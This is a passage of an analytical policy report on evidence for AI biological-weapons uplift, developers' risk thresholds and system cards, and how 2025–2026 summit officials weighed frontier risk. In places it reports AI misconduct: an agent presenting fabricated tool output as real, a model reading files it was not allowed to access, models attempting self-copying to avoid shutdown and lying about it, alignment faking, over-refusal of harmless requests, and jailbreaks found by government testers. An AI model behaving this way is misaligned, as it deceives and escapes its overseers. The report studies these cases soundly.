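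### Written tests and planning trials in 2025

The next important result came in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners developed the test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model's results, the full test has 279 questions, more than half of which need an image, and excludes explicitly hazardous material.

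In the hardest version of the VCT, each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on five statements would answer correctly about 3% of the time. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of them, was already available when the test appeared.

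Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below expert level on public biology tests in early 2023 but had since clearly passed it. Developers could therefore no longer cite below-expert scores on these tests as a reason for reassurance, although a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Progress was also uneven. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the company's threshold of 27.

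Anthropic also tested people in a trial reported in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven developers it assessed, the institute credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

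People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The result contributed to the company's decision to release the model with extra safeguards. RAND had found the opposite on a similar task. Anthropic plausibly attributed the change to better models, but they may explain only part of it, because RAND's teams had to work around refusals and Anthropic's participants did not. The groups were also so small that a few unusually able people could have changed the size of the effect.

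Later that year, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on a written virology task. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, they scored about twice as high with the model as with the internet alone. The result matters because biologists who already know how to work in a laboratory need less help than novices and can better spot a model's mistakes.

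The first evidence from real laboratories was weaker. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic procedures, some of them using Claude, and saw no sign of uplift. The company was surprised by how well everyone did, including those who had only the internet. This suggested that practical skill, which many specialists had considered a strong barrier, might be easier to acquire. But the trial had too few people and its tasks were too easy to settle whether Claude helps or how hard the skill is to acquire.

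### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 18 February 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

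Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the tasks, and had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed. The five tasks used harmless materials and represented skills involved in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers announced in advance that their main outcome would be whether participants completed the three core tasks. Staff assessing the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

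Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. On this outcome, there was no sign that AI helped.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had fixed in advance.

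### How large an uplift the trial could not exclude

The main result rests on only nine successes. The calculation below shows how much uncertainty that leaves.

- Success rate with AI: 4/77 = 5.2%
- Success rate with the internet only: 5/76 = 6.6%
- Difference: 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points

The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance from one such trial to another:

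√[(0.052 × 0.948)/77 + (0.066 × 0.934)/76] ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A simple 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −8.8 to +6.1 points. That formula is unreliable when successes are so rare. Newcombe's method, which handles small numbers better, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

The upper end of this interval matters most for safety, because the trial could not rule out an increase of 6.9 points. If 6.6% of novices can complete the tasks with the internet alone, an increase of that size would roughly double the share, to 13.5%.

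The uncertainty looks even larger as a ratio. People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, but Hong and colleagues calculated a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect of AI could be to cut the success rate by about three-quarters or to raise it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. The interval for the ratio looks wider than the interval for the difference because the control group's success rate is also uncertain. If the true rate without AI were 3%, multiplying it by 2.5 would add only 4.5 percentage points.

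Before the trial, the researchers expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a gain of about 21 percentage points and slightly more than a doubling. The data rule out a gain of more than 20 points, which is good evidence that the absolute gain was smaller than expected. They do not rule out a doubling, so they provide little evidence on whether the relative gain was also smaller.

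Both the difference and the ratio matter. The difference is how many more people in every hundred would succeed. The ratio is the factor by which the expected number of successful attackers would grow if the number of attempts stayed the same. Doubling even a small number may be serious when each success could start an epidemic.

The trial was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. A trial this size would find a significant result only about 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73% of the time if AI tripled them. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the researchers' significance test. The researchers had calculated that 150 people would be enough, but they had assumed that far more people would complete the tasks.

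METR (2026), one of whose researchers was a senior author on the trial, reported that the result surprised most specialists and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

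Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make real work harder. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Anthropic co-sponsored the study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was among the funders. AI companies could benefit from a finding that their products add little danger, but there is little reason to suspect that the funding influenced the result. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and published their analysis code.

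### Why written tests show larger effects

Eight days after the laboratory trial appeared, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which appears to show the opposite result. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

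The study collected many answers from few people. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with AI and without it, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had tested AI models before, and a few found some of the questions and answers online, although Zhang and colleagues had asked them not to look. These weaknesses make the exact multiple uncertain, but they probably cannot explain an effect this large.

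The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. A written test requires information, which a language model can provide. In a laboratory, a person also has to handle equipment, keep samples free of contamination and recognise when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show these skills.

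Written tests also leave out part of what a user would have to do, because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the correct technical terms. A novice in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong, which details to give the model or whether its answer is sensible. In the hardest core task, models often gave wrong technical details. People with AI asked for supplies sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

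Some participants may have used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which casts some doubt on the idea that better habits alone would have produced a large uplift.

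The results also depend on how researchers count success. In the computer study, each additional correct answer raised the score. In the laboratory trial, someone who completed two of the three core tasks counted as a failure. If AI helped only with growing cells, where success was 1.25 times as common with AI, completion of the whole sequence would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. A trial of 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect that difference.

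For governments, the written results are therefore a warning about how quickly expert knowledge is becoming available, while the laboratory trial is better evidence of what a novice could do with that knowledge in mid-2025. Neither provides much evidence about experienced biologists who can already do the practical work.

### Trials with 2026 models

Anthropic ran two more trials for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which it published in April 2026. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card. Participants had to produce a virology protocol in one trial and a plan for a catastrophic scenario in the other.

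*Section 2*, another summary, reports that people using Mythos Preview in the protocol trial made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The older Opus 4.5 did better than its successor Opus 4.6, which suggests that chance or differences between participants had a considerable effect. The improvement with Mythos Preview is therefore less certain than it looks from the averages. In the catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both highly improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out.

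Scores on written tests kept rising. Mythos Preview reached 57.4% on the VCT, more than two and a half times the experts' average. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. This was the company's overall assessment, not the result of a single trial.

By December 2026, the models in Active Site's laboratory trial were more than a year old. Companies had released four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory. METR recommended running such trials about every six months to keep up with new models. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considered affordable because one leading set of written biology tests had cost more. Finding people able to run such trials was harder than paying for them, and a team of four had worked on this one for more than a year.

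### What was public, and when

The organisers of the Paris summit chose their priorities when the public evidence from controlled experiments was most reassuring. No newer trial had contradicted the 2024 studies by the time the summit opened, but the Report had become less reassuring.

The Indian organisers had different results. The VCT and Anthropic's trials all suggested that models were giving more help with written work. The large laboratory trial, which offered the best support for a less alarmed view, came out on the third day of their summit. The draft declaration was dated eight days earlier, and its passage on security remained unchanged.

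| Date | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Before France set its priorities (by July 2024)** | | |
| 25 January 2024 | Mouton and colleagues | No significant difference between attack plans written with and without chatbots |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI | Small gains with GPT-4, not significant after correction |
| May 2024 | The Report, interim edition | No strong evidence that existing systems posed this risk |
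| **Before the Paris summit (10–11 February 2025)** | | |
| January 2025 | The Report, first full edition | An AI system sometimes wrote better plans than experts with internet access |
| **Before the New Delhi summit (16–20 February 2026)** | | |
| April 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on written laboratory problems |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 | Much better written acquisition plans, in small groups |
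| September 2025 | Anthropic's account of its 2024 laboratory pilot | No sign of uplift among eight people |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists scored about twice as high on a written task |
| 3 February 2026 | The Report, second full edition | Mixed evidence of real-world help |
| **During the New Delhi summit** | | |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues | No significant difference in completing core laboratory tasks; a 2.6-fold uplift not excluded |
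| **After the New Delhi summit** | | |
| 26 February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Novices with AI about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trials with Claude Mythos Preview | Fewer critical mistakes, but no complete protocol |

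## What developers reported about their own models

Companies release new models too often to run a laboratory trial like Active Site's for each one. They therefore rely on quicker, weaker evidence to decide how to release each model, and explain the decision in a system card or similar document. Such decisions about biological risk led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to add their extra safeguards in 2025. They reported nothing comparable on autonomy or AI research.

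### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its first level for weapons is a model that gives someone with few resources enough help to increase substantially their ability to cause mass casualties. No company can test for this directly, so each one works in stages:

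1. Staff choose proxy tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.
2. They run the tests on a version of the model without safeguards, with tools and prompts that bring out as much ability as possible.
3. They compare the results with warning levels. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, to leave time for closer study.
4. A senior person or group judges what the results mean. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group for this, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer.
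5. The company applies the safeguards that its framework attaches to that level, or holds the model back.

The results are only a lower bound on ability, because better prompts or further training could reveal more. Let S be the ability the tests bring out, m how much higher the developer thinks the true ability could be, and T the threshold.

- If S is at or above T, the model has reached the threshold.
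- If S + m is below T, the developer can rule the threshold out.
- If S is below T but S + m is not, the developer cannot rule it out.

Companies do not calculate m, but they make the same judgement informally. If the threshold is 80 points and a model scores 70, a developer that trusts its tests to within 5 points can rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but one that trusts them only to within 15 points cannot. "We cannot rule it out" may therefore mean that a model has become more capable, that the tests have become less informative, or both.

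According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if staff had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

### Biology

OpenAI's deep research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, runs on an early version of o3. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the product's biological and chemical risk as Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. The company expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future" and called for better physical security for dangerous materials.

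Deep research went on sale on 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris summit. OpenAI published the system card containing its warning about the product on 25 February, two weeks after the summit closed.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February after concluding that the model did not need stronger safeguards, but warned that its next models might. In May, it could not reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, at the lower level.

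ASL-3 has two parts. The first is a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to answer a long series of forbidden questions. The second part protects the model's weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers. It includes more than 100 security controls, among them a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take about 28 hours.

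In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was already adding safeguards while planning further studies of how well novices do in a laboratory. A month later, it used those safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with the ability to operate a web browser and run programs. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it was treating the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice. It argued that recent improvements each looked minor but together could carry a model over the threshold.

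The test results fit that cautious wording. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, where all the models already beat the average human score of 40%. It had the best score of any model so far on correcting laboratory procedures, but was still below the median expert's 42%. Staff at SecureBio found it about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required gathering information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured ChatGPT agent.

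Seven outside experts thought ChatGPT agent would most help people with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a partly trained user back by months.

Google DeepMind reached a similar position on 1 August. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model knew enough about some stages of weapons development to reach the alert threshold. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime. It noted that anyone attempting an attack would still need restricted materials, specialised skills and a good deal of luck, because the process often fails.

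These findings are not independent, because both OpenAI products belong to the o3 family and all three companies use virology questions from SecureBio. But three competitors, each with its own staff and framework, decided within about ten weeks that they could no longer rely on ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic's judgements became more serious in 2026. It now uses two thresholds: CB-1 for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with new ones. In a June system card, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 was still below CB-2 but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than before. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. The model rarely had new ideas and made errors that only an expert would catch, and no specialist who tested it rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's.

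In a less reassuring exercise for the September card, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure how much the model contributed, but it suggests that AI can make up for some missing expertise.

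### Autonomy and AI research

The companies' thresholds for autonomy mostly concern AI research. If a model could do much of that research, new abilities might arrive faster than people could test or prepare for them.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for autonomy because it was good at well-specified programming tasks. It did poorly on tests of realistic machine learning research, so the company ruled out a High rating. OpenAI found no further improvement in this area with ChatGPT agent.

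Google DeepMind also placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think below its critical levels for machine learning research. The model averaged 0.96 on a set of research engineering tasks, where 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. The company evidently did not consider a near-expert score on short tasks enough to show that a model could automate research. The model solved only three of 11 tests of situational awareness and one of four tests of its ability to act undetected, and Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the critical levels for deceiving its overseers.

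Developers' reports from around the time of the New Delhi summit were mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a regular assessment of all its models together. Anthropic later wrote in a system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that the report had expressed concern about speeding up AI development, though the company was unsure how severe the risk was. Google updated its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, the day leaders gathered in New Delhi, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents.

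Anthropic started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February, four days after the summit ended. For the first time, it had delayed internal use of a model for 24 hours to review whether it might damage the company's own systems. When Anthropic published the system card in April, its threshold for AI research was the ability to compress two years of progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

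Part of the reason was that Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the objectively marked tests that they were no longer useful, so Anthropic had to rely more on past trends and its employees' impressions. In the terms used above, m had grown. The model had also improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but outsiders had little means of checking that explanation. Anthropic also admitted finding mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

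In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave two reasons for again placing a model below the threshold. It had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. METR's tests of the model were consistent with this. But in its wider assessment in October, METR attributed most of a rough doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress to AI. If AI caused most but not all of a doubling, the company could still be just below its threshold. Whether it is depends on what counts as "sustained" and how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

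After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accused the company of "gaslighting" its readers about this threshold. METR's estimate was too uncertain to support that charge, but the same uncertainty means that Anthropic's reassurance is no longer secure.

Anthropic made a less disputed change in the September card, raising its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave.

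### The main judgements

| Model | Date | Domain | Judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 25 February 2025 | Biology and chemistry | Medium, close to High | Already on sale; more work on safeguards |
| OpenAI deep research | 25 February 2025 | Autonomy | Medium | Began preparing for more autonomous models |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out the threshold | Release under ASL-3 |
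| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Release with High safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | AI self-improvement | No gain over earlier models | None required |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided | Release with extra safeguards |
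| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Machine learning research | Below the critical levels | None required |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Safeguards continued |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | AI research | Below the threshold, with less confidence than before | Continued monitoring |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | New biological and chemical weapons | Below the threshold, but much less clearly | Limits on access to dual-use biology |
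| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | New biological and chemical weapons | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty | Same limits |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | AI research | Below the threshold | None required |

### What the companies had to gain

A developer can profit from a reputation for building dangerously powerful models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the public version of Mythos 5.2, warns that people could misuse the model's abilities to build biological weapons or launch wide-reaching cyberattacks. The warning may be accurate, but it also helps to sell the model, and the same page advertises the underlying model's high scores in protein design and cybersecurity.

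Companies also want to release models quickly, which gives them a reason to play down risks or delay documenting them. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released its latest model without a model card. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Fortune also criticised OpenAI for publishing its model card for deep research late. Late publication prevents outsiders from questioning a release before it happens, though it does not make the findings wrong.

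A cautious judgement about biological risk made a model look powerful, but it also committed the company to expensive safeguards, so these warnings are more believable than warnings that cost nothing. On AI research, every company concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion was convenient for the companies, so it needs more outside checking.

The safeguards had drawbacks. Anthropic's classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. In a deliberately difficult test of OpenAI's monitor for biological content, about a third of the answers it flagged were acceptable. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think followed safe instructions less well than its predecessor, partly because it refused some harmless requests.

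The effect of safeguards on customers became clearer in 2026. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, flag a question, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects, showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions, so most customers were unaffected. But the safeguards disrupted biologists' work enough that Anthropic later cut the number of blocks in biology by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen safeguards that disrupted customers less.

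Interconnects was more critical of additional limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. Anthropic presented these limits as a precaution against speeding up AI progress. They also make the model less useful to Anthropic's competitors, so they serve the company's commercial interests as well as safety.

### Admissions and outside tests

The companies published several findings that they had reason to hide. OpenAI disclosed that when ChatGPT agent failed to run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it was not supposed to access, and that it was less honest under pressure than other recent models. These admissions make the documents more credible, but they do not show what the companies left out.

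Government tests provide some independent evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to get past OpenAI's biological safeguards before the company released ChatGPT agent. The British team found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. The exercise was only partly realistic, because OpenAI supplied the questions and gave the British testers information that ordinary attackers would lack.

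The two institutes tested the safeguards and did not check whether the product deserved a High rating. Their work is good evidence that OpenAI's first safeguards had serious gaps, but weak evidence about how much the model could help a novice. OpenAI's test of a pre-release version found little benefit for novices. People without a biology background scored 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on another. That test could reliably detect only a large difference.

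### Changing the thresholds

The companies wrote the frameworks themselves and could change them. On the day Anthropic announced Opus 4, the essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier systems. All three companies revised their frameworks between the Paris summit and the end of 2026.

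In February 2025, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk, including persuasion, and could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. By July, it could release a model with High capability if the safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and the model's card no longer rated persuasion. The looser wording of the release rule may make little practical difference, because the old rule also gave credit for safeguards, but dropping persuasion narrowed what the company had to report.

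Google DeepMind also changed its list of risk areas. In August 2025, one of the four areas was deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In November, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed harmful manipulation as the fourth area instead and called the company's approach to misalignment "exploratory".

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. Its earlier policy required it to decide which safety level each model needed. Under the new policy, it still reports whether a model has crossed a threshold, but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can be more informative, because a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. However, a broad judgement that risk is "low" is harder for outsiders to check than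 a rule linking a test result to a safeguard.

Anthropic later changed the CB-2 threshold as well, as its *Risk Report* (2026) records. The new threshold requires more help from the model but less potential harm. Under the April version, a model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the September version, it had to replace the rare human expertise needed to develop a new weapon, but the potential harm only had to be "catastrophic". A model that made expert attackers much faster without replacing any of them could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. This matters because Anthropic had said in June that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

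Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This was Anthropic's most restrictive decision, and the company noted that its framework had not required it. A company can therefore be more careful than its framework requires, but governments cannot count on it to make that choice voluntarily the next time.

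### What summit organisers could have read

Before the Paris summit, developers had published little about the risks of their models. Organisers could read the companies' first frameworks and see that OpenAI had raised its rating for biological risk to Medium. OpenAI's report that its models were close to High, and Anthropic's warning that its next models might need stronger safeguards, came out two weeks after the summit. The reports available beforehand therefore gave the French organisers a reason to keep biological risk on the programme, but not evidence of an imminent danger.

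The Indian organisers had much more evidence. All four biological judgements of 2025 were public more than six months before their summit, and three leading companies had already paid for extra safeguards. They could reasonably have doubted that novices could now build weapons, since the companies had not claimed that, but it would have been harder to argue that the question was too speculative for a session, especially as France and India had agreed at Seoul to work on thresholds for this kind of misuse.

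The companies' reports gave less cause for concern about autonomy. By February 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models fell short of the levels that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic did not publish its much less confident judgement on Mythos Preview until two months later. The New Delhi organisers could therefore have cited developers' own findings to defend giving AI research and loss of control a small place on the programme, but not to defend leaving out biological weapons.

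## Reasons given for the new agenda, tested against the evidence

Officials gave several kinds of reason for moving the summits away from frontier risk, and each needs a different test. A factual claim, such as "this danger is exaggerated", can be checked against what researchers knew at the time. A claim about priorities, such as "access to AI matters more to us", can be reasonable even while the danger grows. A statement of interest, such as "we want the investment", may explain a choice, but it isn't a reason for people who don't share that interest to agree.

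### What officials said

President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day of the Paris summit with a speech aimed largely at investors. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment and offered data centres 35 sites and France's surplus nuclear electricity. "We are back in the race now," he said. He made no claim about the size of the risks, but the speech was not his full view of AI, since he left regulation for the leaders' session the next day.

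JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke the next morning. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). He added near the end that some safety concerns remained valid but that leaders had to choose their focus, according to a fuller text, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025).

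The main speeches at New Delhi were similar in tone. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, divided the world into people who see fear in AI and those who see fortune, and put India in the second group (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, was the most hostile to the old agenda and doubted that the summits' new names were "much more than cosmetic" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

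The table sorts the main statements from these speakers and from Anne Bouverot (the envoy who organised the Paris summit for Macron), Ashwini Vaishnaw and the British government.

| Speaker | Claim of fact | Claim of priority | Statement of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron, Paris | None about risk | AI should serve humanity and respect creators and children | Investment, and a larger role for France and Europe |
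| Bouverot, Paris | There is no evidence that AI could escape human control | Opportunities deserve time as well as risks | None |
| Vance, Paris | Companies that ask for safety rules are often market leaders | Opportunity comes before safety | American leadership, with the most powerful systems built in the US |
| British government, Paris | AI poses a challenge to national security | Governance needs more practical clarity | Signing was not in Britain's interest |
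| Modi, New Delhi | Sharing code makes AI safer | Access for the Global South, child safety, labels on AI content | India as a place to develop AI |
| Vaishnaw, New Delhi | AI brings harms as well as benefits | Balance the two and reach every citizen | More than $250 billion of infrastructure pledges |
| Kratsios, New Delhi | The risks are "speculative" | Adoption, with rules for particular uses | Exports of American AI, and no global governance |

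Only Bouverot and Kratsios said a frontier risk lacked evidence. The others mostly said something else mattered more or would benefit their countries. Macron, Vance, Modi and Kratsios cited no study of AI risk in their speeches. Kratsios cited industry benchmarks to show that American models were better than their competitors.

The new agenda depended little on a belief that AI had stalled, as European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's speech in Paris showed. She said that developers had released three generations of ever more powerful models in just over a year, and that some people expected near-human reasoning within another year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She then said that this summit was about action.

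Britain, by contrast, objected that the Paris statement did too little on security. Torchio reported that a spokesperson for the prime minister also said the initiative was not in the national interest. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley stayed within the institute's work despite the new name.

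### Testing the claims of fact

Bouverot said there was no evidence today that an AI system could escape human control, and she used "science fiction" to describe the mood around the Bletchley summit in late 2023. Transformer described her position more broadly shortly before the Paris summit, reporting that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

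She was right that no existing system was known to be capable of escaping control. The Report's first full edition, published about a week earlier, described a broad consensus on that point. But "no evidence" was too strong. In December 2024, Apollo Research had placed leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked about it. That same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed that a version of Claude could strategically mislead its developers during training. Because the experiments were artificial and the copying could not have succeeded, they were weak evidence of what models could do in the real world, though better evidence of what models might try to do.

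Bouverot (2025) treated the subject more seriously in an article published three days after the summit. She listed loss of control first among the concerns that AI raises, ahead of concentrated power, jobs and the environment.

She had also said that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. That is sensible when deciding what a declaration should state as fact, but using the same rule to choose subjects would exclude any danger that experts disagree about, however severe, and governments most need advice on those dangers.

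According to Campos and Touzet's commentary for RUSI, banners in the main hall in Paris read "Science, not Science Fiction", and the organisers played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. Some predictions from 2023 were exaggerated, and the controlled experiments of 2024 had found little biological uplift from the chatbots then available. But the slogan did not distinguish human extinction from a terrorist's use of a chatbot, and the Report had become less reassuring about weapons by the time of the summit.

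Kratsios made his claim a year later, when the evidence was different. He warned against focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks", but did not say which risks he meant. Elsewhere in the speech he gave climate and equity as examples of "risk-focused obsessions", so frontier risk may not have been his only target.

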